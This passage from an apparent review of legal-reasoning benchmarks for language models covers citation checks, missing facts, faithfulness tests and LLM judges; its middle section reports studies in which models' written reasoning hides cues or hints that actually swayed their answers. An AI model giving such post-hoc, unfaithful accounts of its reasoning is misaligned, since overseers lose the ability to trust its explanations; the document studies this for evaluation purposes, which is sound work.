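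Zhou and colleagues later compared LawThinker's method with ReAct, one of the three search methods in the table, using five newer models and their own questions. With GPT-5.4, the share of attempts containing a fault in the agent's own work, such as a contradiction or a misread search result, fell from 60.1% with ReAct to 46.2% with LawThinker's method. It rose with the other four models. The share containing an error of law or fact didn't fall by more than 0.3 percentage points with any model. This suggests that the checks don't reliably catch legal mistakes in other settings. It doesn't refute the earlier results, because Zhou and colleagues had removed LawThinker's memory tools and their questions were not trials.

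A process score of this kind records that a stage took place, but is little evidence of how well the judge conducted it. An agent could ask both parties for evidence, ignore what they produced, and still complete the investigation stage.

### Facts that a model gets wrong, invents or never asks about

A step in a chain of reasoning can contradict the file, add something the file doesn't contain, or leave out something important. Contradictions are the easiest to catch, because a grader needs only the step and the passage that conflicts with it. To show that a model invented a fact, the grader has to read the whole file and decide whether the statement was a fair inference from it.

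Omissions are harder to catch because the law determines which facts are important. Chen's message of June 2024 looks like part of an ordinary quarrel between former spouses. It saves his case only because a demand restarts the time limit. A grader who didn't know that rule would see nothing wrong with a response that left the message out.

Sometimes the file lacks a fact that the answer depends on. If Chen described his case to a model without mentioning the message, the model should ask whether he had demanded the money before suing. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) describes SG-LegalClarify, a test of this ability. Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, developed it with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.

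Legal professionals wrote 1,100 questions about Singapore law and left necessary facts out of 760 of them. Each of the 760 also has a complete version, which makes 1,860 scenarios. Scale AI tested 19 models on them. A model can put questions to a simulated user before it answers. Three LLM judges then apply 12,546 expert-written criteria covering the issues, the rules, their application and the conclusion.

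Without web search, the models asked no questions in about 39% of the scenarios with missing facts. They asked unnecessary questions in about 28% of the scenarios with complete facts. When facts were missing, they asked on average only about 39% of the questions that the experts considered relevant.

An outcome score can reward a model that fails to ask for facts it needs. One of Sehwag's examples is a driver who wants to know the penalty for speeding on an expressway. The answer depends on the type of vehicle, the speed and the driver's existing demerit points. If a model assumes a car and a clean record without saying so, it will give the right answer to every driver who fits that description, even though nothing the driver said supports the assumption.

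Asking about every missing fact did not ensure a right answer either. When models with web search did this, they reached the correct conclusion in 55.6% of trials, a wrong one in 32.1%, and no conclusion in 12.3%. Gaps in legal knowledge probably explain some of these failures, since even with web search the models met only 56.5% of the criteria for stating the applicable rules. Sehwag does not report how often models reached the right conclusion without asking, which would be the closest measure of luck.

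### Citations that don't exist, don't fit or are out of date

A database can show whether a cited source exists. LawThinker looks up citations in a collection of 55,347 Chinese legal provisions, so it should reject a citation to Article 1300 of the Civil Code, which does not exist. The same lookup catches misquotations. It also catches a citation to the wrong paragraph of the right article if the response says what the paragraph contains.

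Checking whether a source supports the point is harder. Some cases are clear, such as Zhou and colleagues' example of a model that cites Article 1062 of the Civil Code on a married couple's joint debts, when the article is about their joint property. But the child support question that Yang and colleagues use to show the danger of a bad citation is less clear than they suggest.

In their example, direct reasoning relies on Article 985 of the Civil Code, but they call that article inapplicable and Article 122 the correct ground. Both articles let a person recover a benefit that someone else gained without a legal basis, and Article 985 adds three exceptions. One covers payments made to fulfill a moral duty, which Chen's former wife might well invoke. A lawyer could reasonably cite Article 985, and an argument that cited only Article 122 might miss her best defense.

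A source can also be real and relevant but no longer in force. The two-year limit that Zhou and colleagues list as an error was the general rule in China until October 2017, so a model could easily have learned it from older material. None of their 27 labels is specifically for outdated law, which makes such mistakes hard to count. A checker can't always apply the newest version, because older law may still govern older events. It has to compare the date of the events with the date the law changed.

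*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) found the same problems in early commercial legal research tools that searched a publisher's database before answering. The tools, from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, made false statements or cited sources that didn't support their statements in roughly 17% to 33% of responses. One answer from Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the U.S. Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a real case and did establish that test, so a check for invented cases would have missed the error. The percentages describe products from 2024 and are weak evidence about current ones.

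Finding the right law still seems difficult even when a system checks that its sources exist. For the provisions it cited, LawThinker scored 23.2 in civil trials and 40.4 in criminal trials, compared with 17.3 and 33.9 for direct reasoning. These scores measure whether the citations are correct and complete, so both wrong and missing provisions lower them.

Low citation scores can also come from the scoring method. The simplest method is exact matching, which accepts a citation only if it is identical to one in the reference. If the reference for Chen's case listed only Article 122, exact matching would reject Article 985. The problem is worse with case law, because courts restate settled principles in many judgments. When Lee and colleagues built LEGIT, their benchmark of Korean judgments, they found at least 25 case identifiers for a single legal point. If the reference listed only one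 of them, exact matching would reject at least 24 others that a lawyer might cite.

A better scorer would compare the legal principles that the response and the reference cite cases to support. *SG-LegalCite* (2026), a benchmark for finding precedents in Singapore law, is built around such principles. But two cases that state the same principle may differ in authority. Only Singapore precedents bind Singapore courts, while foreign ones are merely persuasive. An English case could therefore match the reference on the principle but be a weak basis for claiming that a Singapore court must follow that principle.

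### Reviewing a finished decision

Another way to test these skills is to give a model a complete decision and ask what is wrong with it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *AR-BENCH* from real Chinese criminal judgments and added errors to some of them, in the charge, the prison term or the fine. The benchmark has 8,700 annotated judgments, and 14 models had to detect whether a judgment contained an error, classify the error and correct it.

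| Task | Highest accuracy | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an error | 92.3% | Kimi-K2-Thinking |
| Classify it | 94.8% | Qwen3-Max |
| Correct it | 74.1% | Qwen3-Max |

The detection figure overstates Kimi's performance because sound and faulty judgments were not equally common. When accuracy on each kind counts equally, Kimi averages 84.2% and Qwen3-Max 89.8%. Fines were harder for the models than charges or prison terms, especially fines set as a multiple of the money involved in the crime. To check such a fine, the model has to find the right amount in the facts before it can apply the legal range.

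Li and colleagues also varied what Qwen3-Max was given. It detected errors with 91.8% accuracy when given only the facts and the altered decision. Adding the court's original, sound reasoning raised this to 97.1%, probably because the reasoning no longer matched the decision. In the most realistic version, the reasoning contained the error too, and accuracy was 94.6%. Adding the text of the cited statutes lowered accuracy by between one and two points in both versions, although some of the statutes in the realistic version were wrongly cited.

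These results are weaker evidence about faulty reasoning than they seem. Every planted error changes the charge, the sentence or the fine, so a model can find most of them by working out the decision itself and comparing it with the one given. Qwen3-Max did nearly that when it reached 91.8% without seeing any reasoning. Li and colleagues did not test whether models notice a bad ground in a judgment that reaches the right result.

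Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RuleTrek*, grade the reasoning and the answer with separate tools. Their 240 problems require an agent to find rules and facts scattered across many files. The subjects include tax, public procurement and cybersecurity, but not court cases. Ordinary code checks the answer. An LLM judge gives the derivation, meaning the written steps from facts and rules to the answer, four marks from 0 to 100:

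- F for using the right facts
- R for applying the rules correctly
- C for calculations and other operations
- S for whether the steps are complete enough to support the answer

If A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the final score is

A × (F + R + C + S) / 4.

An answer scores 0 if it is wrong, even with nearly perfect reasoning, or if its reasoning is worthless. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest average score, 55.3. When the researchers gave it the relevant rules instead of making it search for them, its average rose only to 60.4, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. The average score across 11 models fell from 76.5 on problems with at most three rules to 23.6 on those with at least 14.

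In one tax problem, missing a rule led to errors in later steps. A taxpayer had a short-term loss of $5,000 and a long-term gain of $35,000. The rules require combining these into a net gain of $30,000, but Qwen3.8-Flash missed that rule because it was in another part of the files. The model used the loss alone as the net gain and calculated a tax of $16,564. When given the rules in advance, it calculated the correct tax of $15,644, and its derivation scored 97.75.

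Multiplying the answer score by the derivation score gives a strict overall score but hides the two separate scores. A model that gets 60% of answers right, with an average derivation mark of 92 on those answers, scores about 55, the same as a model that gets 80% right with an average mark of 69.

### What programs, references and lawyers can check

The following division assumes that a benchmark's builders can pay a lawyer to prepare each case once, but not to read every response.

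| Check | What it needs | Example from Chen's case |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist, and does it say what the response claims? | A database with current and past versions of the law | Article 1300 does not exist. |
| Has the time run out? | A program, once a lawyer has settled the rule and the relevant dates | Three years from June 10, 2024 |
| Did every required stage take place? | A program with a list of stages and any fixed order | The court heard both sides before deciding. |
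| Does a step contradict the file? | An LLM judge with the file, and people to check a sample | The test was in 2022, not 2023. |
| Did the response overlook a decisive fact, or fail to ask for one? | A reference for the case | The message of June 2024 |
| Is it the right type of dismissal? | A reference that gives the reason as well as the result | The court would dismiss a late claim, not the action. |
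| Does the source support the point? | A reference with several acceptable sources, and a lawyer for any others | Article 122 or Article 985 |
| Does an exception apply when the facts are open to argument? | A lawyer | Whether Chen paid out of moral duty |

Programs are most reliable for questions that the law has already reduced to a text, a date or a list. They can easily check every response for invented articles, but passing this check only means that the sources are real. With a reference for each case, a grader can also look for omissions, which can't be seen from the response alone. The reference has to record why each fact matters, or a grader won't recognize the same point made in a different way.

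Lawyers are still necessary when a response relies on a source or argument that the reference doesn't mention. A benchmark could send only these responses to a lawyer and add each decision to the reference, so later graders don't have to settle the same point again.

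## Testing the reasoning by changing what the model is given

All the scores described so far depend on text that a model writes, which may not show how the model reached its answer. A model could reject Maria's insurance claim because she reported the leak after 45 days, but then write a sound argument about slow leaks in which a grader would find nothing wrong.

A chain of reasoning is faithful only if it reflects what produced the answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that even steps consistent with each other may be an explanation produced after the fact. Researchers therefore change the case, the instructions or the chain itself and see how this affects the answer.

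The next table does this with Maria's claim, using two imaginary models. One checks only whether the policy covers the damage, and the other checks only the 30-day deadline.

| Version of the case | Right decision | Coverage model | Deadline model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow leak, reported after 45 days, deadline waived | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Burst pipe, reported after 45 days, deadline waived | Pay | Pay | Reject |
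| Slow leak, reported after 10 days | Reject | Reject | Pay |
| Burst pipe, reported after 45 days, no waiver | Reject | Pay | Reject |

The two models give the same answer on the original claim and different answers on every edited version. Both could write the same argument about slow leaks in the original case, so a grader who saw only that argument couldn't tell the models apart.

### Whether the chain affects the answer

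*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites early work by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that models justified their answers without mentioning that a biased prompt had influenced them. Soon afterward, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut models' chains of thought short or inserted a mistake, then asked the model for its answer.

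In one question, 30% of a people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's chain of reasoning, the model went on to calculate 6% and chose 4.67% from the options. The chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on that set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

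Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) showed that this kind of measure can be misleading. Weak models often gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought because they favored a particular option letter.

Models trained to reason at length do somewhat better. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) scored how accurately models reported a cue that had swayed them. For one kind of cue, DeepSeek R1 scored 61 out of 100 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary model, scored 9. For another kind, both scored 0. Jia and Mu also cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, in which reasoning models reported using a hint less than 20% of the time.

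Jia and Mu took right answers from Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, corrupted one step in each chain of reasoning, and made the model continue from there. The final answer was then wrong in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on general exam questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning problems. A further experiment used the same kinds of corruption on easy and hard tasks and confirmed that difficulty explained most of the difference.

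A low figure can be a good sign, because a careful person would also work around an obvious slip. It matters whether the written reasoning mentions the correction, but this is hard to measure. When Jia and Mu gave an LLM judge four versions of its instructions, the share of recoveries it classed as silent ranged from 4% to 89%.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) placed a plausible but flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning. They counted a response as faithful if the argument changed the model's conclusion and the model never switched position without explaining why. Twelve open models met this standard in 50% of cases overall and 70% on multiple-choice legal questions. Accuracy had almost no relation to faithfulness once the researchers allowed for differences between models and tasks. However, under their formula a model also counts as unfaithful if it openly rejects the flawed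 argument and keeps its original answer, which is what a lawyer would want it to do.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, changed the law instead. They asked seven open models whether a state had violated one article of the European Convention on Human Rights, then asked about an unrelated article while keeping the facts the same. In their invented example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters. This raises an issue under Article 8, on private life, but not obviously under Article 3, on torture, so the verdict should change.

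Across four legal datasets, the models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of responses. Naming it was easy in the human rights cases because the question contained the article's number. Swapping the authority changed the verdict in 30% to 77% of human rights and U.S. Supreme Court cases, and in 0% to 22% of cases in a task about the holdings of precedents.

These figures may understate how much the models' answers depend on the law they are given. Half of the 30 human rights cases in each comparison were violations of the original article. If none of the 30 violated the unrelated article that replaced it, a model that was always right would change its verdict only half the time. Six models changed 31% to 59% of their verdicts when the researchers swapped Article 8 for Article 3. Rewording the question without changing its meaning altered 14% to 23% of verdicts in the five models tested,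 so some of the changes were probably noise. In the task about holdings, the researchers replaced only the name of the precedent, so a careful reader could rightly choose the same holding based on the surrounding text.

### Why an unfaithful chain can still be worth grading

A grader can check a model's argument, like a court's judgment, without knowing how its author reached the decision.

*Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026) describes another reason to care about justifications. On a view more moderate than that of the legal realists, judges have preferences, but the results they can reach are limited because they know they must justify them under legal doctrine, the established body of rules and tests.

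Faithfulness matters more to the insurer, because a sound argument about slow leaks won't help it predict the model's decisions if the model actually rejects every late claim.

### Adding guidance one level at a time

Calais, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonic Scaffolding as a Diagnostic Lens for Legal Reasoning in LLMs*, tested 17 models on 3,123 multiple-choice questions from the Brazilian bar exam. They asked each question at seven levels, adding part of an expert solution each time. Law professors had written the solutions for an exam-preparation website, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted them into the parts of FIRAC. The last column shows what the guidance might look like in Maria's case.

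| Level | Guidance added | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | |
| 1 | Facts | The pipe leaked for months, and the insurer waived the deadline. |
| 2 | Issue | Must the insurer pay? |
| 3 | Name of the law | Section 4 of the policy |
| 4 | Content of the rule | The policy covers sudden damage but not slow leaks. |
| 5 | Application | A leak that lasted for months is slow. |
| 6 | Conclusion | The insurer can reject the claim. |

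The results for one question form a string of digits, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Calais and colleagues calculate three measures from these strings:

- Errors-to-Success (E2S) is the lowest level at which the model answers correctly.
- Success-to-Errors (S2E) is the number of levels from that first right answer to the next wrong one, or 0 if no wrong answer follows.
- Stable Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly at every level.

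The paper's example is 011101, which has six digits because it leaves out the level for the name of the law. The model fails without guidance and first succeeds at level 1, so E2S is 1. It next fails at level 4, so S2E is 4 − 1 = 3. The question doesn't count toward Stable Accuracy, even though the final answer is right.

The next table gives results for five of the models. Sabiá-3 specializes in Brazilian Portuguese, and Jurema-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra training in Brazilian law.

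| Model | No guidance | Up to name of law | Up to content of rule | Full guidance | Mean E2S | Mean S2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 95% | 96% | 99% | 100% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Sabiá-3 | 74% | 79% | 89% | 97% | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 61% | 67% | 88% | 98% | 1.20 | 0.42 |
| Jurema-7B | 59% | 59% | 70% | 84% | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% | 51% | 66% | 74% | 1.93 | 0.78 |

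Providing the law's name helped much less than providing its content. Gemma-3-27B's accuracy rose by one percentage point when it was given the name and by another 21 when it was given the content. Many of its wrong answers without guidance were therefore probably due to missing knowledge of the rules. A single accuracy figure would not have distinguished these errors from errors in applying the rules.

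GPT-5.2 was highly stable. For mid-sized models, Stable Accuracy was up to 30 percentage points below ordinary accuracy, which Calais and colleagues take as evidence that ordinary accuracy overestimates legal reasoning. But requiring seven right answers in a row also lowers the score of a model that makes only occasional random errors. If a model knows every answer but slips 3% of the time at each level, independently, its accuracy is 97% and its Stable Accuracy is 0.97^7, or 81%.

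But small slips can't explain the largest drops. A model that fell from 60% to 30% would have to slip about 11% of the time at each of the six later levels. Calais and colleagues also ran the questions three times with the answer options in a different order and took the majority answer. If slips were independent between runs, the majority vote would cut an 11% rate to about 3%. But Jurema's mean S2E fell only from 1.04 to 0.91, which suggests that most of its reversals were not random.

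In another check, the researchers shuffled each model's results among questions while keeping its accuracy at each level the same, and Stable Accuracy fell sharply. They see this as a sign that the original strings reflect coherent reasoning. But the drop could also have happened simply because some questions are easier than others or because a model had memorized some of the answers.

S2E is harder to interpret. Calais and colleagues say that lower values mean greater stability, but under their formula this is true only of zero. The string 1011111 has an S2E of 1 because the model fails at the next level, while 1111101 has an S2E of 5 because the model fails much later. An average S2E combines how often a model fails with how late it fails. A model that fails at once on 30% of questions averages 0.3, while one that fails after five levels on 10% of questions averages 0.5 and looks less stable.

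Jurema tended to succeed earlier than Qwen2.5-7B, which left it more levels at which to fail, and it was more accurate at every level. This weakens the finding that legal training made Jurema less robust than Qwen. Still, some of Jurema's failures were misreadings of the law. In one case, a mechanic caused damage while working for a repair shop. Jurema wrote that the shop would have to pay only if the mechanic couldn't, but Brazil's Civil Code makes the employer directly liable.

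A wrong answer at the last level is weak evidence about legal reasoning, because the model already has the conclusion and only needs to match it to an option. Gemma-3-4B, the smallest Gemma model tested, still got about one in six questions wrong at that level.

All three measures use only the chosen option, so they score outcomes repeatedly. They are good at exposing guesses, since someone who guesses among four options will almost never be right seven times in a row, but poor at exposing a wrong reason for the right answer. A model that at first wrongly cites lateness as its reason for rejecting Maria's claim will reject the claim again when it is later given the correct ground, and so count as stable.

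### Removing facts and switching sides

For *CourtReasoner*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2025) took 50 American court opinions, removed the court's reasoning and asked AI systems to write it, telling them which side to support. Lawyers and paralegals then graded the complete analyses. (This is a different Han from the one behind RFEval.) One case concerned whether a motion to change a court's judgment had given a dismissed professor at a Nebraska state college more time to appeal.

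The systems could search the internet, so they might have found the original opinion. To make copying harder, the researchers ranked the facts by their importance to the court's reasoning and deleted one at a time. The system then had to reach the same result without that fact. In another version, it had to argue for the side that had lost.

The graders checked each analysis at three levels, and each level had a score from 0 to 4:

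- Citation relevance: do the cited precedents bear on the question?
- Constraint extraction: does the analysis identify the conditions that each precedent sets for its conclusion?
- Argument validity: does the analysis show that the facts meet those conditions?

If a citation was irrelevant, the graders did not check its conditions or arguments. The table gives the average scores for GPT-4o Deep Research, which got the highest citation and argument scores when it had all the facts.

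| Condition | Citations | Conditions of the precedent | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facts | 3.33 | 2.96 | 3.08 |
| Most important fact deleted | 3.00 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Second most important fact deleted | 3.06 | 2.69 | 2.63 |
| Least important fact deleted | 3.13 | 2.75 | 2.69 |
| Arguing for the losing side | 2.42 | 2.17 | 2.25 |

Deleting the least important fact lowered the scores nearly as much as deleting the most important one. If the system had depended on the decisive fact, only deleting that fact should have lowered the scores much. The extra instructions may explain part of the drop, because they also told the system to avoid the court's own method. The low scores for the losing side are also hard to interpret, because a human lawyer arguing that side would often have weaker precedents too.

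Other systems scored lower in most conditions. When the most important fact was missing, the average score for arguments was 2.17 for Gemini Deep Research, 2.58 for OpenAI's o3 with search, 2.40 for an open-source research agent from LangChain, and 2.50 for a system the researchers built to search a database of case law. All these systems date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

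*CourtReasoner* reports that more than 60% of the outputs contained invalid arguments and more than 53% contained irrelevant citations. It doesn't explain how it derived these rates from the scores, and such rates depend heavily on the threshold chosen. When GPT-4o was given all the facts, 79% of its analyses scored below 4 for their arguments, but only 12% scored below 3. A score of 3 means that most of the arguments are valid, with minor gaps.

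Two graders gave the same score 67% to 92% of the time, depending on the system and the level, and they tended to agree least about arguments. The sample sizes are also unclear. The paper reports that GPT-4o argued for the losing side in 50 responses, but the published percentages can't come from 50 responses and could come from as few as 12.

The graders' comments show faults that a score for the outcome would not reflect. In a South Dakota case, GPT-4o correctly wrote that gross negligence and willful or wanton misconduct mean the same thing in that state, but it cited no case to support this. In an Idaho case, o3 discussed whether a judgment was enforceable, even though the parties had agreed to it and the court could not review it on appeal.

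### Giving the model the doctrine

Engel and colleagues, two of them at Germany's Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, tested models by giving them additional legal doctrine. If models use doctrine only to justify a decision they have already made, the additions should not change that decision.

They asked seven models to predict and justify 13 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of assembly. The models received a summary of the facts, prepared by the court's staff before the decision. This avoids the weakness of benchmarks such as LEGIT, which take their facts from the finished judgment.

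The models worked under six conditions. LLM judges compared the models' reasons with the court's, and these comparisons make up most of the reasoning score, which runs from 0 to 1. The scores in the table are averages over the seven models.

| What the model received besides the facts | Right outcomes | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 0.64 |
| The court's four-stage test | 75% | 0.64 |
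| Relevant passages from the court's guide | 80% | 0.68 |
| A map of the concepts and cases in the guide | 87% | 0.71 |
| Both the passages and the map | 90% | 0.71 |
| Both, combined into a plan for the case | 96% | 0.78 |

Stating the test made no significant difference to the outcomes or the reasons. The models had probably learned it already, as GPT 5.4 seemed to have in the study of freedom of expression. Detailed doctrine helped on average, but GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting fell from 85% right to 54% when given the relevant passages.

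The gains don't prove that doctrine guided the models' reasoning. GPT-5 wrote the plans in the last condition, so weaker models got help from a stronger one. The researchers told it to set out questions and precedents without assessing them, but what it chose to call decisive could still point toward a result. The guide is from 2025 and may mention some of the test cases. The test also used only 13 cases. The researchers chose them because the court had decided them after the training data of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 ended, but newer models' training data might include the decisions.

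Good reasons and right outcomes were only loosely connected. Without any added doctrine, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted all 13 outcomes correctly and Gemini 3 Pro only five, yet both had a reasoning score of 0.61. Engel and colleagues also tested whether a composite score for legal reasoning was higher when a model predicted the outcome correctly. In a pair of one right and one wrong prediction, the right one would score higher about 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. In the published figures, however, models that retrieved no doctrine have a composite score a quarter lower than their reasoning score, so the composite partly measures which condition a model was in.

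### What editing and reading can each detect

Editing a case can show that a model's decision depends on something the model never mentions. If changing only a claimant's nationality changes the decision, then nationality affected it, even if every chain of thought discusses only the policy. A grader could not discover this by reading the chains alone.

Editing the facts of a case works best as a test when a lawyer knows how the edit should affect the decision. For *JPO* (2026), a study of criminal judgments, legal experts changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the severity of an injury or the quantity of drugs. The researchers then counted how often the model's decision changed as it should. They had reason to check because the model learned from explanations by a "teacher" model that had seen the real judgments, and in early experiments the teacher had started from the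 judgment and reasoned backward.

Reading a model's reasoning can reveal a false premise in a single response, even one that doesn't affect the result, and shows which sentence to correct. Editing the input may reveal that a model decides late claims badly without showing whether it overlooked the waiver, misread it or treated it as invalid. *Position* (2026) describes combining the two methods by reading which factor the reasoning presents as decisive, changing that factor and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

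This test can fail when a decision has more than one ground that would be enough on its own. Suppose the insurer had never waived the deadline, so that Maria's claim failed both because it was late and because the leak was slow. A model that relied on both grounds would still be right to reject the claim after an experimenter changed the slow leak to a burst pipe. To learn whether the model had considered coverage, the experimenter would also have to change the facts so that Maria reported the damage on time.

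## How far human and machine graders can be trusted

Most process scores come from language models, and researchers evaluate those models by comparing their scores with those of human graders. These comparisons commonly use two measures.

Krippendorff's alpha measures how closely graders agree. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, but it can also treat a small difference between two marks as less serious than a large one. For numerical marks,

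alpha = 1 − D / E

where D is the average squared difference between the marks that two graders gave the same response, and E is the average squared difference between marks drawn at random from the whole set. If D is 1 and E is 9, alpha is 0.89. A common rule of thumb asks for more than 0.67.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a scorer separates good responses from bad ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen good response scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with a tie counted as half. A perfect scorer gets 100% and a coin toss gets 50%. Only the order of the scores matters, so a grader that gives every response high marks can still have a high AUROC, but alpha falls when one grader is consistently more generous than another.

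### Lawyers and models marking the same issues

To test the grading of LEGIT, their benchmark of Korean judgments, Lee and colleagues hired seven licensed lawyers and split them into two groups that could not communicate. Both groups marked responses to the same 44 cases, containing 300 issues. For each issue, the lawyers recorded whether the response covered it and whether it reached the court's conclusion. The marking guide required them to be generous about coverage, accepting any legally equivalent argument, and strict about conclusions, including amounts and dates.

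| Graders compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| The two groups of lawyers | 0.87 |
| Lawyers and the GPT and Gemini models | 0.62–0.74 |
| Lawyers and Gemma-3-12B | 0.53 |
| Lawyers and Gemma-3-4B | 0.20 |

The lawyers took less than 13 hours in total, or about 77 seconds per issue, which suggests that the list of issues was clear. The stronger models agreed with the lawyers fairly well, though the lowest agreement figure among these models was below 0.67.

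Lee and colleagues found that one judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rarely rejected an issue that the lawyers had accepted but often accepted one that they had rejected, because it treated similar legal concepts as the same. Gemini 2.0 Flash also graded the twelve models in the LEGIT benchmark, so their scores are probably somewhat too high. A larger judge would not necessarily be stricter, since GPT-4.1-mini was stricter than GPT-4.1.

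The alpha values measure agreement on total scores, and half of LEGIT's total depends on the court's order, so two graders can get a high alpha without agreeing about the issues. Suppose they always agree about the order, which is right in half the responses, but give points for the issues at random, with a standard deviation of one point. The mean squared difference between their scores for the same response (D) is then 2, the difference expected if scores were paired at random (E) is 14.5, and alpha (1 − D/E) is 0.86. The lawyers probably did agree about the issues, because their guide was so specific, but their alpha of 0.87 isn't enough by itself to show it.

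Lee and colleagues also asked the language models to give each response a single mark from 0 to 10. The prompt included the full judgment and described responses worth 0, 3, 7 and 10. Even so, the models agreed with each other less than when they marked each issue separately.

A judge giving one overall mark has to decide which issues matter, how many points to deduct for each omission and how to combine everything into one number. Two judges can read a response the same way and still choose 5 and 7. When researchers supply a list of issues, they make those decisions in advance, and the judge answers only narrow questions. In a case with seven issues, a mistake about one of them changes the LEGIT score by at most 0.71 points, whereas one misreading can shift an overall mark by several points. But judges that share a lenient reading of the law will also agree with each other, so their agreement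 doesn't guarantee accuracy.

### Errors that depend on the task

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o was also a lenient judge when it marked language models' answers to the written part of the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. It had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it gave much higher marks than the examining committee, and its comments dealt mainly with surface features.

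An LLM judge can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about fire regulations, people accepted 72.0% of a model's answers and the judge accepted 62.1%. In 10.8% of all cases, the judge rejected an answer that people had accepted, often because it matched the official answer but was less specific. The judge accepted an answer that people had rejected in only 0.9% of cases. Lowering this model's score on the assumption that all LLM judges are lenient would therefore have increased the error.

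Agreement between human and machine graders also depends on whether a person or a language model wrote the text. On BenGER's German exam cases, Nagl and colleagues found that their judge's average mark was within 0.01 points of the blind human reviewers' average, but similar averages can hide errors in both directions. The judge's marks for whether the result was right correlated with human marks at 0.76 on opinions written by people and 0.62 on opinions written by language models. The correlation fell by a similar or larger amount for finding issues, knowing the law and covering problems in depth. Benchmarks mostly grade text written by models, so testing a judge on student exams can overstate its reliability.

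### Skill at spotting wrong answers

RGDT-Bench, the benchmark of decisions under written rules, gives some evidence of how well graders judge reasoning when every answer is right. Zhao and colleagues prepared a set of responses, half of which had complete warrants, and measured how well 15 LLM judges and three existing reward models could identify that half.

The scorers saw the question, the reasoning and the decision, but not the reference warrant. The judges were told to estimate the probability that a response had stated every required ground, even if one finding was enough to settle the case. Zhao and colleagues also trained three versions of a 9-billion-parameter model. The table gives AUROC for the two best judges and the three trained versions.

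| Scorer | All responses | Right answers only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, best over all responses | 70.5% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, best among right answers | 67.6% | 57.3% |
| Trained on outcomes, without seeing the reasoning | 67.3% | 51.9% |
| Trained on outcomes, with the reasoning | 73.0% | 58.9% |
| Trained on warrant labels, with the reasoning | 79.9% | 69.2% |

GPT-6.1 Sol scored 70.5% at grading reasoning, which may overstate its skill. A model that never saw the reasoning, and had only learned to predict whether a decision was right, scored 67.3%. It could score this high because a response with a wrong decision always counts as incomplete.

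The published figures give a rough estimate of how well this shortcut could score. About 78% of the responses in the balanced set had right answers, so about 43% of the incomplete responses had wrong answers. A scorer that used only the correctness of the answer would always rank a complete response above one with a wrong answer, but would have to guess among responses with right answers. Its AUROC would be 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.5, or about 72%, slightly higher than that of the best judge.

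By the same arithmetic, GPT-6.1 Sol ranked a complete response above one with a wrong answer roughly 90% of the time, but above an incomplete response with a right answer only 56% of the time, so much of its apparent skill at grading reasoning came from spotting wrong answers.

Among right answers, the 18 scorers ranged from 49% to 57%, so their ranking means little. The larger DeepSeek model ranked first, but it had given incomplete warrants for nearly half of its own right answers. Some judges accepted almost every warrant. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, passed 98.4% of the complete warrants among right answers but caught only 10.5% of the incomplete ones.

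An incomplete warrant can be a sound argument, and a judge without the reference has to work out which grounds are required, so these results don't mean that language models can hardly recognize bad reasoning. The legal experts who agreed with 87% of the automatic labels had the reference. Their agreement ranged from 97.8% on contracts to 79.4% on basketball transactions, and their first review left 104 of the 720 responses undecided. LEGIT's judges, who also did fairly well, had the court's list of issues. Giving a grader a good reference may therefore improve grading more than using a stronger model would, although nobody has tested this on the same responses.

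Training the model on warrant labels raised its AUROC among right answers from 58.9% to 69.2%. On the 720 responses that experts reviewed, its AUROC was still 66.8% when measured against their labels instead of the automatic ones, so the model had learned more than the quirks of the labeling program. But it caught only 33.6% of the incomplete warrants among right answers and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the complete ones. It was also trained on other cases from the same benchmark, so its score is weak evidence of how it would grade a court judgment or an exam.

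The benefit was smaller when Zhao and colleagues used the models to choose the best of 16 responses to a question.

| How the response was chosen | Complete warrant | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 51.0% | 72.6% |
| By the model trained on outcomes, with the reasoning | 59.5% | 82.0% |
| By the model trained on warrant labels | 60.7% | 82.5% |
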